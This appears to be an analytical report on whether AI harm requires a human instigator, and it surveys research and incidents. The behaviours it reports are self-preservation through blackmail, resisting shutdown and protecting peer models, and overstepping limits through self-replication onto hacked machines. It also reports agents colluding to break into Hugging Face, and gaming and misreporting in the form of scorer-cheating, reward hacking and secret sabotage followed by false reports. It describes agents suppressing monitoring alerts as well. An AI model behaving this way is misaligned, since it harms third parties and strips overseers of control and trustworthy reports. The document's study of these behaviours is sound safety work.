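| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |

The last column leaves out runs in which a model refused. That is reasonable for a test of ability, since a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, but it overstates how often the models copied themselves when asked. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 12 of its 82 runs (15%). Refusals are also weak protection, because the researchers could often get around them by describing the task differently, and anyone with a downloadable model can train it not to refuse.

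The researchers had Claude and GPT install Alibaba's model rather than copy themselves, because neither has access to its own files. The results show how well the two can break into an unfamiliar computer and set up a large AI model on it. They may also suggest how well downloadable models will do once they catch up. Progress has been fast. An earlier Claude model, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of runs.

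Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its own warning in October 2026. Its researchers looked at internet-connected household devices, which often have poor security. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Somewhat stronger models did complete it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic expected small models to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

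Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are much less certain in a research review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the later models that did best in Palisade's tests. Those newer tests have shown that AI can copy itself onto a weakly protected computer when told to.

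### Would it do so unasked?

Whether an AI system would copy itself without being told to is more relevant to the fear of AI acting alone than whether it can, but there is much less evidence that it would. In its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute said there was not yet any evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether 21 models would copy themselves while running an online service. The instructions did not mention copying, and each job had ten trials. In one job, the service was receiving more requests than it could handle. Adding copies is a normal solution, and most models added some. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so in every trial, but Qwen always made more copies than the job required, and Claude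 never did. The ability to copy was therefore a poor guide to how recklessly a model would copy itself.

In another job, the agent had to keep the service available while an outside process kept shutting down parts of it. This time Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials. Zhang and colleagues call it escaping when an agent sets up a separate copy beyond the reach of that process, but the agent could complete the job only by doing this. The closed models ran on their companies' servers throughout, so no copy of Claude in this experiment was independent of those servers.

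The more worrying result is that some agents kept copying themselves against orders. In a variation on the first job, Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to use any of the shared computing resources, which ruled out making copies. OpenAI's o4-mini had copied itself in nine of ten trials before, and now did so in two. One of the Alibaba models still made copies in nine of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but by their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. When they also told the agents that any that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They see this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a rule, but one extra trial is hardly enough to show that.

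Pan and colleagues at Fudan also report cases in which a system doing an unrelated task detected a plan to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions. Their summary also mentions systems that found ways to survive a shutdown command, but in that test the researchers had told the system to avoid being shut down.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a more recent test, in which several agents had to translate the same program into different programming languages without knowing about one another. When their work clashed, they wrote self-replicating malware (software that does damage) within four hours and used it to attack one another, though nobody had asked them to. Like Morris, the agents had written a separate program that copied itself, and they had not copied their own models.

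In all these cases, the copying helped with a job or kept the system running to finish one, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument about off switches. None of them shows a system with a general tendency to copy itself. This is only partly reassuring, because AI agents will do many jobs in which an extra copy would help.

### Could the copies survive outside a laboratory?

A system that copied itself unasked would still have to find a computer to run on. Palisade told its agents which computer to attack. Outside the test, they would have to search for one that had an expensive graphics processor with enough memory and a flaw they could exploit. Air and colleagues think that finding such computers is probably the main obstacle, and they did not test it. One of the models they used takes up about 119 gigabytes, so moving it can produce a lot of suspicious network traffic. Hintze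 likewise expects that people would easily detect a current large model spreading secretly, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a typical detection time of ten days for companies with an intruder on their systems. A copy that tried one computer an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If just over one in 240 succeeded, each copy would produce more than one successor on average, and the population would grow. That success rate looks frighteningly low, but the calculation assumes that a copy could find 240 suitable computers and that nobody would notice its attempts.

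Household devices would give copies far more places to run, though these machines are much weaker. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic gives smart ovens and off-brand television boxes as examples. The company expects that such replicators would spread slowly but be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point at which to stop them. It advises people to secure their devices and to prepare for a world in which the replicators "are here to stay".

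The machine evolution Butler imagined is further off. Pan and colleagues warned in 2024 that copies of AI systems might form an "AI species" and conspire against people. Hintze points out that a model that copies its own files makes perfect copies, which leaves natural selection no differences to act on. Hintze also tried a method that does produce differences, in which a small language model trains its own successor. After about two days of training on a powerful processor, the successor beat random guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Very small programs did evolve in Hintze's experiments, and some evolved to stop mutating. Hintze is more concerned about programs like these, because somebody could cheaply breed one to exploit a security weakness.

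Evolution isn't necessary for copies to do harm, of course. The Morris worm never evolved at all.

### The headlines and the experts

The press widely covered Palisade's study, in which humans ordered AI models to copy themselves. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, says that the models did it "without any help from human co-conspirators", which is true only of the steps after the order. If the same agents had attacked a hospital on a similar order, a person would have started the harm.

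Min's Euronews article, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, opens with scientists watching "AI chatbots copying themselves". Min then corrects this impression, explaining that the researchers didn't use the public chatbot apps, that GPT and Claude installed Alibaba's model and not their own, and that the computers had deliberate security flaws. Someone who read only the headline would learn none of this. Min also calls the study the first known demonstration of self-replication by AI. Palisade, which ran the study, claimed only that it was the first in which a model broke into a computer and then copied itself there.

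The headline of Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that experts think it is too soon to panic. Jeff Watkins, who works on AI at a consultancy, told the magazine that the study showed a series of fairly standard break-in techniques, not a new form of life. He thinks the most powerful models currently need too much computing power to copy themselves, and that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are the more realistic near-term danger. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at a business school, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the speed of improvement was new.

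Palisade warns about what could happen if the improvement continues. Air and colleagues write that once an agent has left its original computers and begun copying itself, there is "no single off switch", only a growing population of copies that nobody owns. Landymore's article quotes a blunter version of the warning, that we are fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

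These reactions differ less than the headlines suggest. Watkins is talking about the near future and Palisade about where the trend leads. Air and colleagues also discuss people deliberately releasing AI worms, and then AI that copies itself on its own initiative, which they say faces more barriers. A rogue version of a company's best model would first have to steal or recreate its own files and then find enough hardware to run on, while a criminal can download a model and tell it to start copying itself.

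## What AI systems have done without being told to

Palisade's agents broke into other computers because researchers told them to, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to access it. Investigators know an unusual amount about why they did it, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Two employees of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 of these records. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

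### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measured how good its models were at hacking with a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to get a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

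Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended weakness doesn't work in 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so a task that no model had solved was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

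The agents weren't supposed to discuss anything. They did so by leaving messages on a server inside OpenAI that supplied them with software.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving one another notes on the server, and some get onto the internet. One OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They decide that the test can continue. |
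| 4 to 7 July | The agents' heavy use brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board, and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new board by asking for help. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and shares them. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until the company locks them out. |
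| 13 to 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems. |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI notices, connects the activity with the break-in, and tells Hugging Face and the public. |

About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

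Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face about its own agents' part in the attack until 20 July.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their records and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the records, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags without the attack.

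METR sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Each agent could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 cited a broader interest in getting credentials or computers that the group could share, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

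OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up the answers. The difference matters little here, because both are ways of cheating in a test.

None of the listed motives is a wish to hurt anyone. That is reasonably good evidence, but it has limits. METR did not look into whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR noticed that the model sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

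The agents understood that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents that were using the board when the attack began soon joined in. METR found at most six that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. This counts against the idea that AI agents do such things only because they misunderstand what people want.

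The agents also didn't fight for their own survival, as machines in films do. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent agreed to end its run early when its peers asked, even though it still had a very large budget of computing time. It reasoned that it had little chance of passing anyway.

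### Did a person start it?

People gave the agents a hacking task, switched off safeguards and launched tens of thousands of them at once. Nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI wanted one. The harm does not count as human-started under the definition used here.

OpenAI did order hacking, so the attack was much closer to the agents' instructions than if they had been doing somebody's accounts. In that respect it resembles the case of the gang that orders a blackout in one district and gets one across the region. But the gang wanted to do harm, whereas OpenAI's target was test software that it was entitled to attack. OpenAI is more like a locksmith who tells an apprentice to practise on a lock in the workshop. If the apprentice picks the neighbour's lock instead, the locksmith hasn't ordered a burglary, but did teach the skill and may have left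 the workshop open.

The agents did follow orders from one another. A quarter of the 100 agents had joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job or because they were dividing up the work. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, when it dropped its objection. Seen alone, that agent appears to have acted on instructions, but they came from other software, on a board that began with an agent asking for help.

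OpenAI says that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is accurate, though the company has an obvious reason to prefer that description to one about what its staff missed in May and June. If the staff had seen where things were heading and let them continue in the hope of a break-in, a person would have started the harm. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response in July didn't realise what the message board meant. That could make the company careless, but it wouldn't mean that anyone there told the agents to do it.

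### Blackmail in a made-up office

Earlier evidence came mostly from staged tests that harmed nobody. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in scenarios set at a fictional company. It gave the model information that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that in most of these scenarios the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

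Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the testers prompted it to think about the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. Anthropic said the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. The test is good evidence that a model could come up with blackmail by itself, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen in a real office, where the model could usually raise an objection with someone instead.

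Anthropic and its collaborators found similar behaviour in models from other companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It also describes a case outside testing, in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to change his mind. Judging whether a person started this would require knowing what the agent's owner had written in its instructions.

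### How much depends on the prompt

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that prompts, the instructions and other text a model receives before it starts work, accounted for much of the blackmail and sabotage in such tests (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Many of the prompts had stressed how important it was that the model achieve its goal. When the researchers left out such wording, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost zero. They added that businesses hardly ever write prompts like that.

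A strongly worded prompt in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* gives the model the goal of spreading renewable energy, tells it to make sure it succeeds in the long term, and adds, "Nothing else matters." A model that then deceives someone who gets in the way has arguably taken its instructions literally.

Two other Google DeepMind studies had similar findings. Palisade had reported that some models resisted being shut down mid-task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt said clearly that allowing the shutdown came first. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks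 in Google's real research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but some did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal.

A few weeks after the March finding, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a result that seems to contradict it. They had one AI model assess another's work or manage its files, when doing the job honestly would get the other model shut down. The prompt didn't ask the first model to prevent this, but all seven models they tested sometimes did, for example by inflating the other's scores or disabling the shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other model had been good. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, concludes that models can pursue "unassigned goals" that override the ones users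 give them.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the task, so the March explanation can't account for this case. But the researchers did give the model a cue in the documents it read, which described its relationship with the other model. That cue doesn't fully explain the behavior, since all seven models gave some protection even to models they had worked with badly.

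The two results also conflict less than they first appear to. DeepMind's finding was about models saving themselves. In the Berkeley experiment, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when no other model was present, which fits "almost nothing" quite well. With another model present, the figure rose to 31%. Song says her team doesn't know why a second model makes such a difference. Its possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of the training data, an overly broad idea of what counts as harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. In a later replication, the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as readily as an AI that might be shut down, so loyalty among machines is not the only possible explanation.

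If the prompt explains the behaviour, a person came closer to starting it than under any of the other explanations. But telling an agent that nothing else matters is not ordering it to commit blackmail. Similarly, a manager who tells the sales team that only the numbers count hasn't ordered fraud, even though some fraud would be unsurprising. A person would have started the harm only if they wrote the prompt hoping that someone would get hurt.

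The prompt doesn't explain the July incident well, because the agents' instructions ruled out what they did. Omissions from the prompt may have mattered more. After the incident, OpenAI tried the same kind of test with the instructions and supporting software from one of its public products. In early experiments, this could reduce the tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. If the omissions did matter, people contributed by leaving out a restraint, which is even further from giving an order.

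### Some models do it far more than others

The same situation can lead one model to cheat and another to do as it is told, so the prompt can't be the only cause. Lynch and colleagues put 12 models through a simulation in which an AI research assistant has objected to an experiment that it believes will leave another AI model unable to say it withdraws its consent. The project leader overrules the assistant and restricts where it can post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the experiment to change nothing, then reported that the experiment had gone well. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions.

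Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. One other model interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did so secretly in 200 runs. Models interfered openly much more often, blocking or changing the experiment and telling the team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, and its successor, Opus 4.7, did it in two.

With 20 runs per model, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82% for Opus 4.6, and between 3% and 30% for Opus 4.7. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two is probably real, but many smaller differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers also adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had looked for a version that would trigger the behavior in that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's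 output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do outside one.

An AI system can also turn on its user, in a sense, for a reason many people would approve of, such as protecting others. In another of these simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was helping the founder of a failed start-up and discovered that he was hiding from his investors a payment to himself. In one run it told the company's lawyer. The founder ordered it to stop, but it later warned the investors while he was away. Nobody had asked it to report him. An agent that had misread the accounts could have done the same to an honest founder.

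### What the training rewarded

Models differ partly because their developers trained them differently. OpenAI thinks training contributed to the July attack. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security flaw, copied the original and earned a reward. Another agent had to set the time of a post on a test website that didn't allow this. It took control of the computer, changed the time and also earned a reward. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely.

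OpenAI then searched its records for more examples. Attempts to probe the systems around a task became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did serious cases of forbidden communication between agents. The company trains its models to work in teams, which may be why they began to cooperate where they shouldn't have. The models had also learned to be persistent and rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible.

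This is probably the best available explanation of why so many agents behaved alike, and it also accounts for why they kept cheating when it no longer helped. However, it comes from OpenAI itself, because METR did not investigate training. It also doesn't establish how much of the later attack resulted from the increase in cheating during training, which OpenAI says only "may have contributed".

On this explanation, people caused the behaviour without ordering or intending it. They rewarded results, and a break-in was sometimes the quickest way to get one. The agent that went to the coin's old location had learned the wrong lesson in the same way, though with much less serious consequences. By contrast, a trainer who rewarded break-ins in order to produce an agent that attacks other companies would have started the harm.

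### Sub-goals that follow from the task

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a capable agent may not need training in break-ins if breaking in helps with whatever it is trying to do. The agents on the message board had many different tasks, but 66 of the 100 that METR looked at sought credentials or computers for general use. Some could not say how Hugging Face would help, but expected that more access would be useful for something.

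The theory's best-known prediction, that agents will try to stay switched on, fits less well with what happened in July, when some agents agreed to end their own runs. The off-switch calculation can explain part of this. An agent gains from staying on only if it can still finish its task, and several of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. The calculation doesn't explain why they cared whether the others passed, which must have another cause, such as the training in teamwork.

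DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance fits the theory better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted to finish its work. The Berkeley result fits badly, since saving another model from shutdown did not help the first model with its assigned task.

If sub-goals are the cause, nobody has to want harm, and the person who set the task may have wanted something useful. This explanation should worry people most about ordinary use, since it doesn't require a badly worded prompt or a reward that accidentally encouraged the behavior. It is also the hardest to separate from the others, because an agent that seeks access for its usefulness looks just like one that was rewarded for seeking access in training.

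### Stories about hostile AI

Language models learn from text that includes novels and film plots in which a computer turns on its makers, and articles warning that a real one might. Some researchers suspect that a model can learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave.

Anthropic said in 2026 that the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company said its later training had made the problem neither worse nor better. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the model most likely learned the unsafe behaviour from science fiction stories. Showing Claude examples of good behaviour wasn't enough to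 fix this. The company had more success when it taught the model why the bad behaviour was wrong.

A developer's statement about its own model deserves some weight, since outsiders can't inspect the training data. It is also convenient for the developer, because it shifts some of the responsibility to novelists. Testing the idea properly requires training otherwise similar models on different text.

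In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on text about AI affects its alignment, in what they call the first controlled study of the question. They trained a set of models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI became more misaligned. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and removing most of the text about AI also lowered it. Post-training, which rewards good answers, reduced these differences.

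The experiment is strong evidence that such text can influence a model, because the researchers controlled what each model read. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because the models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the better-behaved ones had read text that the researchers wrote for the purpose. OpenAI evidently takes the possibility seriously too. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models trained on invented news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots in which an AI behaved either well or badly.

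Films may therefore affect AI models more clearly than they affect the people who watch them. Pictures of the Terminator barely changed what Americans thought of AI, but changing the text about AI given to a model clearly changed its behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models were given a great deal of such text and the people saw only a few pictures.

The Next Web (2026) finds Anthropic's explanation reassuring in one respect, which is that it doesn't require Claude to have had goals. According to the explanation, the test looked like the start of a familiar story, and Claude continued it. That may well be the cause, but an agent with access to real email could still send the engineer a real threat while continuing a story.

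The people who wrote the stories didn't start the harm. Clarke didn't order a computer to blackmail an engineer, just as a crime writer doesn't order a murder, and many of the people who write about dangerous AI are trying to prevent it. But someone who flooded the internet with such text so that future models would learn to attack people would have started the harm, because they intended it, even if years passed before a model acted on the text and nobody ever ordered it to.

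## What the answer changes: blame and regulation

If a person always has to start the harm, preventing it mostly means stopping people. Police can pursue those who misuse AI, companies can keep dangerous abilities from customers they haven't checked, and courts can make users pay for the damage they do. None of these measures would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because there was no malicious user to catch. If AI can do harm that nobody ordered, the remedies have to apply to the companies that build it. They concern what developers reward in training, how well they seal off their tests, who examines a model before its release, and whether anyone can stop it afterwards.

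Some precautions help whether or not a person has to start the harm. For example, a power company that limits what its grid agent can do is safer from both a gang and the agent's own mistakes. The two views differ most over the need to inspect what an AI company does before it sells anything. Someone who believes that AI is harmless until a bad person uses it has little reason to inspect laboratory tests of a system that customers can't use.

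### Whom people blame

In the University of Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". About 65% agreed, 11% disagreed, and the rest took no side. A quarter of respondents strongly agreed, far more than for any of the seven other statements about generative AI in the set. Another of the statements was that such systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 41.5% agreed.

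It seems odd to blame a tool that only follows orders. The shares of respondents who agreed with each statement, 65.3% and 41.5%, add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% agreed with both, and as many as 41.5% could have. The researchers don't report how many did.

Only 20.2% of respondents agreed that generative AI can tell right from wrong. At least 45% therefore wanted to hold it responsible without agreeing that it has this ability, although we usually excuse small children because they lack it.

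These answers conflict only if "responsible" means that the system deserves blame as a person would. Many respondents may have meant that somebody should answer for a chatbot's mistakes, and the statement didn't let them name anyone else. Its wording also presupposed that the system makes decisions. People often say a bank should be held responsible without thinking it has a conscience. But a bank can pay a fine, while an AI system has no money and can't go to prison, so in practice any penalty would fall on a company or a person.

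Participants in the New York University experiment did have other culprits to choose from. Before they read any articles, Hou and colleagues gave them six situations in which AI had contributed to some harm. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer (a deployer is the organisation that puts a system into use), and the AI system itself from most responsible (1) to least (3). The average rank was 1.8 for users, 2.0 for developers or deployers and 2.2 for AI systems. Random ranking would have averaged 2.0 for each, so people leaned towards blaming the user, but not heavily.

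The choice of situations probably contributed to that order. In every one, a person or organisation was using the AI. For example, a student copied a wrong answer into maths homework, and a city employee put a faulty summary into a briefing. Only one user, who spread false news on a large scale, meant any harm. No AI system did anything unasked, so we can't tell from the rankings whom people would blame for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

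The categories also overlap. In one situation, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong answer about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. The restaurant is both the chatbot's user and its deployer, so people who blamed the restaurant could have put either category first.

These rankings are consistent with the Wisconsin result, because a person can think that an AI system should bear some responsibility and still rank it last of three.

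### Two convenient stories

Critics of AI companies suspect that the companies benefit from talk of rogue machines. According to an opinion piece in the magazine Undark, "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning that the people who build AI and profit from it are also leading the warnings about extinction. One reason it suggests is that pointing to a hypothetical threat is much easier for them than dealing with the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a related complaint from a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

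A company could just as easily blame its users. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm that the state links to ChatGPT, including violence and suicides. Boing Boing's *Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged body count* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue that its models are general-purpose tools with safeguards. If a court accepted this argument, most of the blame for a violent plan would fall on the person who made it.

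Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier says that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. His complaint attributes this to a "quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes" and seeks to make Altman personally liable. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Florida has opened a separate criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's possible part in a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. A person started that harm, but the state evidently doesn't think this settles whether the company shares the blame. So even if every harm did need a person to start it, remedies could still apply to companies as well as users.

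Both suspicions are about motives, and a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. A company also takes a risk if its excuse is "our product got out of control", because it is admitting that it couldn't control the product.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the first charge, that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, all in the United States and the second also in Britain. Everyone except a control group saw five headlines with their opening lines. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

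In both the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

The second experiment's results were less clear. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but also that they were more likely to happen, by 0.36 points. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the first change narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = .051) and the second missed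 it by a wide margin (p = .37).

The drop of 0.42 is the study's best evidence of distraction. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it. The equivalent change there was a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance.

In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That seems right for individuals, since most people can worry about two things at once. But parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so the critics could be right that discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects there, even if no reader becomes less worried about bias.

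The experiments also compared present harms with future ones, which is different from comparing harms caused by people with harms caused by machines. A biased hiring program does harm today without anyone intending it, and a terrorist could use a future model to design a virus. A New York University study offers better evidence on whether stories about rogue AI shift blame away from companies. In it, 97 people read warnings that included an account of models resorting to blackmail. If such stories do shift blame, these readers should have blamed developers less afterwards and the AI systems more.

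The changes were in that direction but tiny. The average rank of developers or deployers went from 1.96 to 2.01, and that of AI systems from 2.24 to 2.17. Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that the warnings made no real difference to the ranking of developers, but their evidence on AI systems was inconclusive. The second set of situations again involved people using AI as a tool. A story in which the AI acted unasked might have given the warnings more chance to change people's minds.

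### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how the law can deal with an act that nobody ordered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

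California doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two laws the state relies on. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. On that description, neither law requires that anyone ordered or wanted the break-in. By contrast, prosecutors could convict Robert Morris over his worm only by showing that he meant to get into other people's computers. California can argue that OpenAI ran unsafe tests and misled the public about them, regardless of what its staff intended.

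The complaint also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". That can be true even if OpenAI could have predicted that its precautions would fail, just as a zoo can predict that a tiger will get out of a broken cage without knowing what the tiger will do next. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were so poor that it could have predicted this. It has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

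OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The spokesperson adds that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI can hardly have been surprised by it. But the reply is also a fair argument for industry-wide rules, since a suit against one company does little about the others.

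The dispute is partly about how much the public knew. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's admission in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

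California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Counting every misleading statement, or every person misled, could produce a far larger sum. Unless the court does something like that, the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models will matter more than the fines.

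The complaint also argues that other people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is a practical reason for making companies liable even when they meant no harm. A company that pays for the damage has a reason to spend more to prevent it, and it can do much more about an insecure sandbox than Hugging Face can.

The complaint mocks the idea of rogue AI but treats loss of control as a very serious danger. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Here, at least, warnings about dangerous machines have added to a state's case against the company that makes them. If California wins, the company will be liable for creating the danger and for misleading people about it, but the attack still won't count as harm started by a human.

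### What people want done

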